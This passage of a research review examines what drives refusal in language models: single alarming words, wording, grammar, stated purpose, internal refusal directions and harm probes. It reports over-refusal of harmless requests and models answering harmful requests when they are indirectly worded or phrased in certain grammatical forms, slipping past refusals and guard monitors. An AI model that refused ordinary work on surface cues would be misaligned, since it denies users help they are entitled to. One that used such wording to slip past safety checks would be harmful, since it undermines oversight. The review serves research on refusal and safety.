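| Llama-3.2-3B | 3% | 32% | 44 points |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 4% | 22% | 39 points |
| Phi-4-mini | 4% | 15% | 57 points |

In the first test, refusal rose by 10 to 49 percentage points. Qwen3.5-27B had the largest increase in points, but Llama had the largest increase in the odds of refusal, which rose about 15-fold, compared with about ninefold in Qwen3.5-27B. The harmful word had the least effect in the middle of the prompt, which is also where guard models most often missed harmful passages.

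The additional refusals in this test were correct because the prompts were harmful, but the added word was unrelated to the harm. The test compared each prompt only with its unmodified version, so adding any other word might also have increased refusals.

The second test does rule this out. The researchers chose three words from each of eight score bins, from the bottom 1% to the top 1%, and 16 more words on which two sets of scores disagreed. They added these words to prompts not used in the scoring, half harmless and half harmful. In Qwen3.5-4B, the change in refusal rose with each bin, from −16.5 points for the lowest-scoring words to +36.7 for the highest. In the other seven models, it rose in five to seven of the seven steps between adjacent bins. The rank correlation between a word's score and its effect was 0.92 in Qwen3.5-4B and ranged from 0.54 (Llama) to 0.96 (Qwen3.5-0.8B) in the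 others.

These effects are large partly because each model refused the original prompts about half the time, and near that threshold a small shift changes many outcomes. If the highest-scoring words raised refusal from 50% to 86.7%, the same change in log-odds would raise it from 5% to only about 26%.

Words chosen for a particular kind of prompt can have a much larger effect. On 20 harmless prompts that Qwen3.5-4B almost never refused, ten words that scored highest on similar prompts produced refusal rates of 26% to 58%, while their neutral counterparts produced at most 9%. In 98.6% of the refusals, the model treated the added word as part of the request, so it may have been refusing a different request from the one the researchers intended. Yet it could often recognise the word as out of place. Asked in a separate chat which word had been inserted by accident, Qwen3.5-4B named the right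 word with more than 90% probability for 267 of 321 harmful prompts with a word added at the end. The added words still raised refusal of those prompts by 33 points.

For the low end of the scale, the researchers picked 24 words that they expected to reassure a model, such as words suggesting an educational or professional purpose. None of the six types of word measurably lowered refusal, and one raised it by 7.5 points.

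Surface cues other than harmful words can also affect whether a model answers. In *EmoRSS*, Miao, Ma and colleagues (2026) put a first-person statement of distress before harmless requests. The share of requests that received no substantive answer rose from 5.7% to 22.9% in Qwen3-8B, but only from 18.2% to 21.4% in Llama-3.1-8B.

### Changing the internal state directly

The word scores predict refusal, but the shift they measure might not cause it. To test this, Zhang and colleagues left the text unchanged and added multiples of the shared shift to the model's internal state just before the response. A dose of 1 equals the average difference between a harmful and a neutral word, and negative doses subtract the shift.

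For prompts that ended with a harmful word, subtracting 1.5 times the shift lowered refusal by 9 to 28 points in the eight models, undoing 41% to 92% of the increase the word had caused. Adding the same amount to the original prompts raised refusal by 4 to 39 points. Half that amount had smaller effects in the same directions. Random changes of equal size moved refusal by at most 2 points.

Random changes might lower refusal less only because they disturb the model less. To test this, the researchers also enlarged the random changes until they altered the model's next-token probabilities on harmless prompts as much as the shared shift did. This required 1.7 to 4.7 times the dose, and the random changes still lowered refusal less than the shared shift in every model.

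Another test on Qwen3.5-4B aimed to cancel the shared shift exactly. The researchers subtracted half of it from the state for the harmful word and added half to the state for the neutral word. At dose a, the remaining difference is

(1 − 2a) × shared shift + prompt effect + word effect + interaction

so a dose of 0.5 removes the shared shift and leaves everything else. Refusal fell by 8.0 points with the harmful word and rose by 8.6 with the neutral one.

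They also tried a wider range of doses on Qwen3.5-4B with the harmless Hard-1K prompts. The log-odds in the last column follow from their refusal rates:

| Dose | Refusal rate | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| +1.5 | 94.8% | 2.90 |
| +1.0 | 93.9% | 2.73 |
| +0.5 | 91.0% | 2.31 |
| 0 | 88.6% | 2.05 |
| −0.5 | 85.7% | 1.79 |
| −3.0 | 67.1% | 0.71 |

The log-odds of refusal rise by roughly 0.5 per unit of dose, which fits a gently sloping logistic curve. The model still refused two-thirds of these harmless prompts at −3, the lowest dose tested, so the dose at which it would refuse half of them lies below that.

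Refusal of OR-Bench's harmful prompts also fell, from 98.6% without a dose to 94.5% at −3. In a signal detection analysis of both sets of prompts, the criterion (c) rises from −1.70 to −1.02, while sensitivity (d') changes only from 0.99 to 1.16. The shared shift therefore mainly affects how readily the model refuses, rather than how well it distinguishes the two sets. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern for several other internal directions, where refusal of both harmful and harmless prompts rises with the dose and then levels off.

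Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the OverKill in Large Language Models*, attributed over-refusal to models paying too much attention to harmful words. They found that a word such as "kill" influenced two older models' safety judgements about equally in safe and unsafe sentences. Zhang and colleagues later found that in Qwen3.5-4B, harmful words received no more attention than neutral ones at the point where the response begins. Most of the shift (73%) came from feed-forward layers, which process each token's state separately. The two findings don't directly conflict, because Shi and colleagues compared the same word in different sentences and weighted attention by its effect on the output.

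### Replacing a word in a harmless prompt

An added word has no role in the sentence, so the researchers also replaced words that do. From each of about 250 harmless Hard-1K prompts that most of the models refuse, they took the word with the highest score for the model they were testing. Another language model suggested up to ten synonyms with no association with harm, and they used the one with the lowest score. As a control, they replaced the word with a score closest to zero. They also tried a random synonym from the list of suggestions, on nearly the same prompts:

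| Model | Refusal of original prompts | Change with lowest-scoring synonym | Change with random synonym | Change with control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 33.1% | −14.5 | −12.0 | −3.6 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 62.9% | −24.6 | −19.9 | −1.8 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 92.9% | −27.8 | −24.3 | −3.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 93.7% | −23.2 | −20.8 | −2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 89.7% | −28.7 | −21.6 | −5.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.7% | −5.2 | −3.5 | −1.1 |
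| Gemma-4-E2B | 87.9% | −26.1 | −18.7 | −2.3 |
| Phi-4-mini | 48.1% | −20.4 | −17.0 | −3.3 |

Replacing one word lowered refusal by 5 to 29 percentage points. Llama's drop is small only because it originally refused few of these prompts. Relative to each model's original refusal rate, the drop ranges from 25% to 44%, and Llama's is 41%. On XSTest's safe prompts, the replacement lowered refusal by 6 to 13 points in seven models and by less than 1 point in Llama.

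Most of the effect comes from removing the high-scoring word, whatever replaces it. Replacing it with a random synonym produced between two-thirds and nine-tenths of the reduction in refusal. Choosing the lowest-scoring synonym instead reduced refusal by another 2 to 8 points, but this difference was statistically clear in only three of the seven models used to confirm the results.

The difference in score between a word and its replacement barely predicted how much refusal fell on a given prompt (rank correlations of −0.05 to 0.16). The shift the replacement caused in the model's internal state predicted it much better (0.31 to 0.80). This is probably because the scores come from words added at the end of a prompt, while the effect of a word inside a sentence depends on the words around it. The scores are therefore a useful dose scale for added words, but for words already in a prompt they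 mainly help identify which one to replace.

A larger problem is that many replacements may have changed the request. No people checked the meaning. Two language models that had not suggested the synonyms judged whether the edited prompts still asked for the same thing. They accepted only 33% and 53% of them, compared with at least 81% and 95% of the controls. Among the edits both models accepted, replacing the highest-scoring word still lowers refusal by 5 to 20 points. Wording clearly matters, but the full 29 points can't be attributed to wording alone.

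Wording also affects how often the models refuse harmful prompts, so their safety behaviour doesn't depend only on what a request asks for.

### How harmless phrases become triggers

*Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) tested one way that training may make models react to particular words, a question Zhang and colleagues did not study. Safety training examples usually pair a harmful request with a response that opens with a stock refusal, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", and then gives a reason. Kim and Kim trained five versions of Llama-3.1-8B on the same 256 harmful requests. In each version, only the responses to the roughly 51 requests containing one chosen keyword included the stock refusal. The other responses gave only the reason.

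They then asked each version 50 harmless questions per keyword. When "shoot" was the chosen keyword, the model answered 72% of the harmless questions containing it, compared with 88% when no training response had a stock refusal. The other keywords had smaller or less clear effects. For "money", the rate fell from 60% to 36%, but it also fell to 42% in all four versions that targeted a different word, so most of the drop was not specific to the keyword.

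Comparing the five versions with each other avoids this problem. For every keyword, the version that had linked it to the stock refusal answered the fewest questions, by an average of 11 points. If the link made no difference, this would happen for all five keywords only about once in 3,000 times. A few dozen examples can therefore be enough to make a model more likely to refuse harmless questions that contain a particular word.

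Phrases with no alarming words can become triggers too. A harmful request usually contains a lot of harmless wording, such as "Can you help me", and ordinary objects and actions. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, define a refusal trigger as what remains of a harmful training example after removing its harmful intent. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents becomes a question about retrieving documents from the cabinet legally. GPT-4o wrote these harmless versions, and the team kept only those that GPT-4o also answered.

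GPT-4o then reworded each trigger at three levels. Level 1 kept all the objects and actions but used different words, level 2 could drop one of them, and level 3 could drop any number. Xue and colleagues tested two models before and after fine-tuning them to refuse harmful requests, with some harmless examples included in the training:

| Test prompt | Llama 3 Uncensored, before | Llama 3 Uncensored, after | Llama 2, before | Llama 2, after |
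|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original trigger | 3.6% | 71.4% | 22.2% | 66.9% |
| Level 1 | 3.2% | 70.6% | 16.6% | 66.1% |
| Level 2 | 3.2% | 64.3% | 14.9% | 62.3% |
| Level 3 | 2.0% | 45.4% | 3.2% | 31.7% |

After fine-tuning, refusal fell as the prompts moved further from the training examples, from 71.4% to 45.4% in one model and from 66.9% to 31.7% in the other. Changing the words while keeping the content barely changed the refusal rate, so the models seem to have learned to refuse certain objects and actions, not just exact phrases. The refusal rates come from phrase-matching, so they are approximate.

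The horizontal axis of this dose-response curve shows how similar a prompt is to requests the model learned to refuse in training, not how harmful it is. Every prompt in the table is meant to be harmless, so severity stays near zero and every refusal is a false alarm. The rewording levels, like severity levels, are only ordinal, so the curve has no meaningful slope.

The evidence that training produced the curve is stronger for Llama 3 Uncensored than for Llama 2. Before this fine-tuning, Llama 2 already refused the original triggers 19 points more often than the level 3 prompts. Fine-tuning raised its log-odds of refusal by 2.0 for the original triggers and 2.6 for level 3, so on that scale the effect did not weaken with distance. In Llama 3 Uncensored, the increase was smaller for level 3 (3.7) than for the original triggers (4.2). Some triggers may also hint at the harmful request they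 came from, which would make them slightly more alarming as well as more similar to the training data.

After Xue and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 Uncensored only on harmful requests, it refused 96% to 100% of the prompts at every level, which left little room for similarity to affect the refusal rate.

Similarity matters for the harmless training examples too, and those closest to the harmful ones were the most effective at preventing over-refusal. Xue and colleagues trained Llama 3 Uncensored to answer 248 of the triggers while it learned to refuse harmful requests. It then refused 21% of ordinary questions in a separate test set, compared with 57% when the harmless examples were about 22,000 general instructions. Replacing the triggers with their level 2 and level 3 rewordings raised the rate to 55% and 60%, respectively. However, the model trained on the original triggers also complied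 with 8.0% of harmful requests, compared with 1.4% for the model trained on general instructions.

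## Surface wording or inferred intent

A single alarming word can change a model's refusal rate by tens of percentage points, but this doesn't mean the model responds only to keywords. To test whether it reacts to surface wording or inferred intent, researchers can check whether refusal changes when they vary the alarming words but keep the request's purpose the same, and when they vary the purpose but keep the words the same.

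Testing both predictions together takes four cells: a harmful and a harmless purpose, each in alarming and in plain wording. XSTest's question about killing a Python process belongs in the harmless, alarming cell, and a question about closing a frozen program would be its plain counterpart. A logistic regression then separates the two effects:

logit P = b0 + b1·harm + b2·wording + b3·harm·wording

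Logit P is the log-odds of refusal. Harm is 1 for a harmful purpose and 0 for a harmless one, and wording is 1 for alarming wording and 0 for plain wording. b1 is the effect of a harmful purpose when the wording is plain, b2 is the effect of alarming wording when the purpose is harmless, and b3 is how much that wording effect changes when the purpose is harmful. b1 and b3 are zero for a model that reacts only to wording, while b2 and b3 are zero for one that reacts only to purpose.

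The coefficients are closely related to measures in signal detection theory. With z-scores instead of log-odds, b1 is the sensitivity (d') for plainly worded requests. If b3 is zero, alarming wording lowers the criterion (c) by b2 and leaves d' unchanged.

### How near-certain refusal hides an effect

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that b0 is −3, b1 is 6, b2 is 2 and b3 is 0:

| Purpose and wording | Log-odds | Refusal rate | Refusal rate if b1 were 3 |
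|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, plain | −3 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Harmless, alarming | −1 | 26.9% | 26.9% |
| Harmful, plain | 3 | 95.3% | 50.0% |
| Harmful, alarming | 5 | 99.3% | 88.1% |

Alarming wording adds 2 to the log-odds of refusal whatever the request's purpose. This raises refusal of harmless requests by 22 points but refusal of harmful ones by only 4, because the model already refuses nearly all harmful requests. With 50 requests in each harmful cell, it would refuse about 48 plainly worded ones and 50 alarming ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Researchers who tested only harmful requests would probably conclude that wording doesn't matter. In the last column, where harm has a weaker effect, the same wording effect raises refusal of harmful requests by 38 points.

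The ceiling can also create a false interaction. If the model refused all 50 requests in both harmful cells, wording would seem to have no effect there, and the estimate of b3 would be about −2. The harmful cells should therefore contain requests that the model refuses only some of the time.

In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) ran a four-cell test of one small model and found that real harm predicted refusal better than alarming wording did (coefficients of 5.12 and 2.20). The model refused 100% of the prompts in both harmful cells.

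Topic also has to stay the same across the cells, because it can affect refusal by itself. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports that the model refused between 8.0% and 99.4% of the questions on five of eight medical benchmarks, which include exam questions and rare-disease diagnosis. On two of them, refusals clustered in basic science, such as physiology and how drugs act on receptors. On the rare-disease benchmark, the model refused nearly all cases of inherited metabolic disease but answered far more about autoimmune disease in adults. The cause is unknown. Still, a study that drew its harmful requests from biology and its harmless ones from cooking could mistake an effect of topic for a reaction to purpose.

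### Changing the purpose

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, kept the query fixed and changed the user's motivation. They used 45 neutral queries. In one, the user requests classic jokes, either for a coffee-table book (benign) or to find ones that could offend certain groups (malicious). Nine models received each query with no stated motivation, with the benign one and with the malicious one. They often complied when the motivation was benign and refused in various ways when it was malicious. Another 440 queries looked harmful but became harmless in the right context. The models refused more of these to begin with, but their responses still changed with the motivation.

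The query's wording was identical each time, so it can't explain these changes. But the wording of the motivation did change, and a malicious motivation tends to contain more alarming language. The experiment is therefore good evidence that models use a purpose the user states, but weaker evidence that they infer an unstated one.

Models may learn this from the feedback they receive in training. Zheng and colleagues also tested six reward models, which score responses so that developers can train a model towards the better ones. For the neutral queries, most of them gave higher scores to full or partial answers when the motivation was benign and to refusals when it was malicious. The models' rankings differed for the queries that looked harmful, and two ranked full compliance first whatever the motivation.

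Meguimtsop and Acuna (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests*, made smaller changes to requests for help with research misconduct, such as hiding a flaw in a study's methods. They had a model rewrite each request so that one feature changed and the misconduct stayed the same, and kept the 116 rewrites that passed their checks. Eight models then answered both versions:

| Change to the request | Requests | Refusal rate | Change in points (95% interval) |
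|---|---|---|---|
| Ask whether the action is acceptable instead of asking for it | 32 | 52% → 88% | +36 (29.7 to 42.2) |
| State the facts that the output would hide | 32 | 49% → 65% | +16 (10.6 to 21.9) |
| State the user's personal motive | 39 | 55% → 63% | +8 (3.5 to 12.2) |
| Replace the goal of misleading others with improving the document | 13 | 44% → 41% | −3 (−9.6 to 5.8) |

The last row comes closest to testing purpose alone, but 13 requests are too few for a firm conclusion. The first row has the largest effect and is the hardest to interpret, because the user no longer asks for the same thing. If the model replies that the action is unacceptable, it has answered the question, but the judge probably counted that reply as a refusal.

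Stating the hidden facts leaves the task unchanged and makes the deception easier to see. The facts needn't sound alarming. In one example, the user wants to leave out that some training images were synthetic. A rise of 16 points is hard to explain by keywords alone and is consistent with a model that infers what the request would lead to.

Some models react much less to such differences. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) tests Minerva-7B on 124 risky requests, each closely matched with a harmless one. The model refused only the risky request in 17.7% of the pairs, both requests in 34.7% and neither in 47.6%. It never refused only the harmless one. Its refusal rates were therefore 52.4% for risky requests and 34.7% for harmless ones, which gives a d' of about 0.45.

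### Changing the wording

The misconduct requests come from a benchmark called SciIntBench. Each of its 270 scenarios has four versions that ask for misconduct, from most overt to most covert, and one harmless version. Besides recording refusals, Meguimtsop and Acuna asked the models in separate conversations whether fulfilling each request would be misconduct:

| Outcome | Most overt | Most covert | Harmless |
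|---|---|---|---|
| Model calls the request misconduct when asked | 98% | 91% | about 25% |
| Model refuses the request | 85% | 33% | 2% |

They conclude that models recognise misconduct but help anyway. But most of the gap between 91% and 33% arises because models need much less evidence to call something misconduct than to refuse it. When asked for a judgement, the models also called about a quarter of the harmless requests misconduct (last column). For the most covert requests, d' is about 2.0 for the judgements and 1.6 for the refusals, so the judgements separate misconduct from harmless work only somewhat better. The criterion differs far more, at −0.3 for the judgements and 1.2 for the refusals.

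Covert wording still affects refusals more than judgements. From the most overt to the most covert version, the z-score falls by 0.7 for judgements and by 1.5 for refusals.

Telling the models to assess each request before responding raised refusal from 58% to 87% across all misconduct requests and from 2% to 6% for harmless ones. Reminding them of ten principles of research integrity instead raised the rates to 86% and 4%. The criterion fell from about 0.9 to 0.2 with the first instruction and to 0.3 with the second, so both made the models much more willing to refuse. Both also made the models somewhat better at choosing what to refuse, as d' rose from about 2.3 to 2.7 and 2.8, respectively. The translation experiments couldn't separate these two effects of their explicit safety check, because every passage was harmful.

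Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, varied explicitness across a wider range of harm. Karne prepared 647 harmful requests in three versions, from one that only implies its aim to one that states it bluntly. Two judge models checked that the versions asked for the same thing, and two people confirmed this on a sample. Gemma-4-31B responded eight times to each version. Karne counts a request as answered if at least one of the eight responses complied, so a request that the model answers once counts as much as one that it always answers. The last column shows which compliance rates are possible given each result:

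| Wording | Requests answered at least once | Possible share of responses that comply |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 52.6% | 6.6% to 52.6% |
| Direct | 11.0% | 1.4% to 11.0% |
| Blunt | 1.9% | 0.2% to 1.9% |

The lowest possible compliance rate for indirect wording is above the highest possible rate for blunt wording. Explicitness clearly matters, but the difference could be anywhere from about 5 to 52 percentage points. The rest of the responses were refusals or deflections.

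An indirect request might be a milder one that the model is right to answer. Karne tested this by grading the answers against the original request. The model refused 344 requests when they were blunt but answered softer versions of them. For 297 of these (86%), two graders both rated at least one answer harmful. Softer wording therefore did little to reduce the harm of answering. It may still have reduced the evidence that the user meant harm, since someone who states a harmful aim bluntly reveals more about their intent than someone who leaves it open.

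Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Mood Matters*, changed only the grammar of requests. They rewrote 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests in seven other grammatical forms and tested 16 models with at least 7 billion parameters. They measured the share of harmful requests that drew a harmful answer at least once in ten attempts. The form that drew the most harmful answers raised this share by 15 to 71 percentage points over the original form, depending on the model.

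Their results for a smaller model, Gemma-2 2B, fill all four cells, but they vary grammatical form instead of alarming wording. In the original form, the model refused all 100 harmful requests and 25 of the harmless ones. In the form that drew the most harmful answers, it refused 76 and 8, respectively, counting every harmful request without a harmful answer as refused. Compared with that form, the original raises the log-odds of refusal by about 1.3 for harmless requests and by about 4.2 for harmful ones, using the same correction for rates of 100% as for d'. The second figure is uncertain, but it would still be 2.8 if the true refusal rate for harmful requests in the original form were 98%.

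So b3 appears to be positive in this model, meaning that form matters more when the request is harmful. Choosing the form with the most harmful answers exaggerates the difference, but an experiment on the model's internals supports the same conclusion. Klerings and colleagues found a feature that responds to the original form. When they amplified it, the model refused every harmful request that it had answered in another form, compared with an average of 18% when they amplified random features. Amplifying the form feature also led the model to refuse 49% to 66% of harmless requests that merely sounded harmful. On everyday requests, they found no sign that the form alone causes refusal. They conclude that refusal depends on a combination of harm and form.

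### Directions inside the model

When a model answers a harmful request, its behaviour alone can't show whether it failed to detect the harm or detected it and answered anyway. Many researchers have therefore looked for signals of harm and refusal in the model's internal state.

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues subtracted a model's average internal state on harmless requests from its average state on harmful ones:

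refusal direction = mean state (harmful) − mean state (harmless)

In tests on 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, adding the direction to a model's state made it refuse harmless requests. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction stopped most refusals of harmful requests.

This was strong evidence that the direction can control refusal, but it left open what the direction represents. The harmful requests came from collections such as AdvBench and the harmless ones from a set of general instructions, so the two groups differed in purpose, topic and wording. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) cites Li and colleagues (2025), who argue that such a direction, when measured at the request, may reflect particular words.

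*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) distinguished two directions in a model's hidden states. The harmfulness direction is clearest at the last token of the request, and the refusal direction at the last token before the response, after the markers that start the model's turn. Pushing the hidden state along the harmfulness direction led models to treat harmless instructions as harmful, while pushing it along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without reversing the model's internal classification of the request. A model can therefore refuse a request that it internally treats as harmless, which might be what happens when it reacts to alarming wording.

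*HARC* (2026) describes a training method that ties the two directions together and reports better safety with no loss of general ability. The improvement suggests that refusal did not closely follow the harm signal before this training.

### Steering strength as a dose

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* calculates a separate direction for each of 11 sets of prompts, including ones where the question is incomplete or the task is beyond the model's abilities. The directions differed considerably, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, but adding any of them to the model's internal state had nearly the same effect on refusal. As the strength increased, the model refused more harmful prompts and more harmless ones, until both rates approached 100%. The choice of direction mainly changed how the model refused, for example whether it cited a policy or asked for missing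 information.

These are dose-response curves with steering strength as the dose, and they look like what a falling criterion would produce. The researchers compare steering to a single control knob.

The test prompts partly determine the shape of these curves. Of the 200 prompts, 100 are harmful and 100 are harmless, and the model normally refuses half of each group. Without steering, both refusal rates are therefore 50% and d' is zero, far from the model's performance on an ordinary test. The curves can show whether steering turns answers into refusals sooner for harmful prompts than for harmless ones, and the two rates rose in parallel.

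Unlike severity, steering strength has a true zero, but it has no common unit. The selected strength was 100 for a Gemma model and 2.5 for a Llama model, so slopes aren't comparable between models.

### Harm remains readable when refusal weakens

Fine-tuning on harmless examples can make a model refuse fewer harmful requests. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, asked whether such models lose the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, or keep that ability but refuse less.

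They trained probes to separate harmful from harmless requests using the internal states of eight chat models. They then applied the same probes, unchanged, to 138 versions of these models that they had fine-tuned on ordinary harmless data. In 84 versions, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 points. They measured the distance between the probe's scores for the two groups with d' and divided it by the distance in the original model. A value of 1 means that the separation is intact:

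| Where the probe reads the state | Fine-tuning weakened refusal | Fine-tuning did not weaken refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the request | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| Last token before the response | 0.38 | 0.87 |

At the end of the request, the separation between harmful and harmless requests never fell below 97% of its original value, even in a model that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. Just before the response, harmful requests had moved towards the harmless side, and they had moved further in versions where compliance had risen more (rank correlation −0.87 between the rise and the remaining separation). At that position, the probe with its original cutoff missed a median of 39% of harmful requests in the versions with weakened refusal and flagged no harmless ones. The fine-tuned models behave as though the criterion had risen while the information about harm was still present earlier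 in the text.

Part of the drift is unrelated to harm. A control probe that detected long requests also showed less separation just before the response, falling to 0.58 in versions with weakened refusal and 0.72 in the rest. But the harm probe's separation fell more than the control's in the versions with weakened refusal and less in the others, so its decline follows refusal more closely than a general change would.

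### What a decodable signal shows about its use

If a probe can predict harm from a model's internal state, the state contains enough information to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. As Cao and colleagues point out, this doesn't show that the information affects whether the model refuses. For example, their control probe could tell long requests from short ones quite well (area under the ROC curve 0.89 to 0.94), but that is no reason to think that length causes refusal.

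A probe that separates harmful from harmless requests may not be detecting harm. Cao and colleagues took their harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench and their harmless ones from general instructions, so a probe that detected alarming words or sensitive topics might do almost as well. They found the same pattern with requests of matched length and with requests from other sources, but ruling out wording would require testing both harmful and harmless requests, each with and without alarming wording.

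Refusal studies could run a better test by training the probe on some wordings and evaluating it on others. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) does this for a different kind of intent, whether users want to share something they made or want criticism of it. Only the opening of each message changes, and no opening appears in both training and testing. The models represented this intent more reliably than they acted on it.

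Klerings and colleagues trained a harm probe on requests in the original grammatical form and tested it on the other forms. Its accuracy was about 70% for all of them, which they take as evidence that models recognise harm regardless of grammar. Guessing would give 50%. Each form had about 60 test requests, which gives a standard error of 6 points, so a moderate decline could have gone unnoticed.

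Karne found that the harm signal does change with explicitness. Gemma-4-31B refused 344 requests when they were blunt but answered them when they were softer. The softer versions scored an average of 3.8 standard deviations lower on the harmfulness direction, measured against the spread of ordinary requests. This is compatible with the findings of Cao and colleagues, who kept the requests the same and changed the model. A model's harm signal for a given text can stay the same through fine-tuning and still be weaker for a differently worded text.

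Showing that a model uses a signal requires intervening on its internal state, as in the tests of single words. Karne did this with the guard model Qwen3Guard, which without intervention flagged 26% of the indirect requests that Gemma answered. Karne then added half of the average difference between the guard's internal states for indirect and blunt versions, and the guard flagged 91%. With a random change of the same size, it flagged 28%.

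Karne then removed the part of the shift that lay along the guard's harm direction, and the guard still flagged 57%. It flagged 70% with a shift calculated only from indirect and blunt versions of harmless requests. Bluntness can therefore change the verdict even when the measured harm signal contributes little, although information about harm may remain elsewhere in the state. An intervention also shows only what a signal can do when researchers change it, and the signal may have less effect in ordinary use.

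Asking a model about harm has a similar limit. Meguimtsop and Acuna collected judgements and responses in separate conversations, and note that a model that recognises misconduct when asked may not recognise it while writing the response.

### Harm and wording together

The evidence best supports a mixed account, in which models represent harm but their refusals also depend on wording. Wording alone can't easily explain why models respond differently to the same query when the motivation changes, or why stating unalarming facts about a deception raises refusal. But grammar also matters a lot, and an unrelated word at the end of a request affects refusal too, which inferred intent alone can't explain.

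Wording could affect refusal by changing how harmful the request appears to the model, or by making refusal more likely without changing the apparent harm. Karne's results for Gemma-4-31B fit the first explanation, since the harm signal fell along with refusal. The grammatical feature in Gemma-2 2B and the steering of Qwen3Guard suggest the second. Both effects may occur in the same model.

A regression could separate them by using the model's own harm signal in place of the researcher's label:

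logit P = b0 + b1·(harm signal) + b2·wording

If wording affects refusal only by changing how harmful a request appears, the wording coefficient b2 should fall to about zero once the harm signal is in the equation. If b2 stays large, wording has an additional effect. None of these studies reports this analysis, and it would work only if the probe measured harm well in both wordings, because errors in the harm signal would leave some of the effect of apparent harm in b2.

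The balance also differs between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied with 5.9% of the misconduct requests it recognised when asked, while GPT-4o complied with 72.5% of those it recognised.

### Whether "intent" is the right word

Karne calls the intent of a request fixed, meaning that readers agree on what the text asks for. But intent usually means what a person is trying to do, and two people with opposite aims can send the same words. A model given only the text can't refuse one of them and answer the other except by chance. "Inferred purpose" is a more accurate term because it describes an estimate that can be wrong.

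People disagree about such requests too. *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* (2026) describes a survey about seven requests that could come from either a legitimate or a malicious user. For each request, some respondents wanted the model to answer, some wanted it to refuse and some were unsure. 49.5% favoured answering a person who wanted to know common gaslighting tactics to recognise them.

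If purpose is an estimate, reacting to words can be reasonable, because words are evidence. Bayes' rule states how much a phrase should change the estimate:

odds of a harmful purpose after the phrase = odds before × likelihood ratio

A phrase's likelihood ratio is how many times more often people with a harmful purpose use it than other people do. Suppose one in 1,000 people who ask about a topic means harm, and a certain phrase is 20 times as common among them. The phrase raises the probability of a harmful purpose from 0.1% to about 2%. If helping a malicious user is 100 times as bad as refusing a legitimate one, the model should refuse requests that contain the phrase and answer those that don't. A single phrase can therefore justify refusal even though 98% of the people refused mean no harm.

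A word's likelihood ratio depends on the rest of the request. Programmers use "kill" all the time, so in a question about a Python process it is almost no evidence of the user's purpose, and its ratio is close to 1. The ratio is also close to 1 for a stray word with no connection to the request. A model that refuses because of such words gives them more weight than the evidence supports. Words are also weak evidence against people who choose them carefully, because anyone who learns that a phrase leads to refusal can avoid it.

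A model learns these associations from its training examples, which may not resemble its users. Karne trained versions of Qwen3Guard on different mixtures of harmful and harmless requests. The harmful ones in the first column are held-out indirect requests that Gemma had answered:

| Training examples | Indirect harmful requests flagged | Indirect harmless requests flagged | XSTest safe prompts flagged |
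|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 23.8% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Harmful requests in original wording, ordinary harmless ones | 42.2% | 0.2% | 13.7% |
| Harmful requests at three levels of explicitness, ordinary harmless ones | 97.8% | 16.1% | 11.2% |
| Harmful and harmless requests at three levels | 88.9% | 1.1% | 9.4% |
| The same, plus harmless requests with alarming words and a penalty for changing scores on harmless text | 87.6% | 1.1% | 4.8% |

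The third version's training data contained deliberately indirect wording only in harmful examples, and the guard began to flag indirect wording even in harmless requests. Adding harmless examples with the same wording almost eliminated this error. Adding OR-Bench's harmless prompts to the second version's training data had the opposite effect. These prompts are indirect and touch on harmful topics, and after training on them the guard flagged only 3.5% of the indirect harmful requests. Klerings and colleagues likewise found that one grammatical form dominated the requests in three public training sets. Training on more varied forms cut the rate of harmful answers to harmful requests from 85% to 8% for the worst form.

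When the wording of a request leaves its purpose unclear, a model can ask about it. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of refusals in conversations about mental health, found that users and clinicians both wanted models to ask clarifying questions before refusing. The clinicians said that they explore the need behind a request, whereas models tend to categorise it straight away. A user can lie in reply, but the model still has more evidence than it had from the first message. Zheng and colleagues favour a partial answer with general information and no actionable detail. In their study of 480 people, it drew less than half as negative a reaction as a flat refusal. A model can also give this kind of answer without establishing why the user is asking.
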